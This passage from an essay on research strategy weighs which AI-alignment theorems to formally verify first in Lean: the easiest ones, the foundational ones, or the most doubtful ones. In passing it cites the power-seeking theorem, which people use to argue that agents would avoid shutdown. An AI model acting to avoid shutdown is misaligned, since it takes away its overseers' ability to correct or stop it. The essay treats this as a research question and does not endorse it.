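Proving the easiest results first would mean starting with the theorem about retargetable decision rules, then the quantilizer theorems, and soon after that the modal agents' outcomes on the chain of worlds. This order is a good way to learn Lean, and it was a reasonable way to limit losses when a formal proof took months of human work. But the results that people are most likely to have gotten wrong come last.

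If the first target should be the result that most other work depends on, the choice varies with whose work counts. For research on proof-based agents, it would be Löb's theorem and its link to arithmetic, which Duclaux and colleagues have already formalized for limited proof search. For people outside alignment, it would be a direct proof of the d-separation theorem using factored sets. For public arguments about AI risk, it would be the power-seeking theorem about average reward, because people use it to argue that agents would avoid shutdown.

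The third policy is to start with whatever is most doubtful. Scholze chose his theorem this way, after obsessing over its proof for a year and still having small doubts. Among the candidates, this policy would favour claims that lack a complete published proof, such as the one about modal agents and WaitFairBot, or Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture about learning processes. Such projects can take a long time and still fail. Before Lorell's success, another researcher spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove the natural latents theorem and another week trying to get it to formalize the result. The model found and repaired flaws dozens of times before the researcher gave up. Anyone who follows this policy should set a time limit and look for counterexamples as well as proofs.

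Doubt is also an unreliable guide to finding errors. Wentworth and Lorell were confident in their 2025 proof, so a search for doubtful results would probably have missed it, while a search for results that other work depended on would have found it immediately. The quantilizer bound is a poor choice because nobody doubts it and little other work depends on it. The average-reward theorem about power-seeking is a better choice because arguments about shutdown rely on it and its long appendix has already turned out to contain a false lemma.
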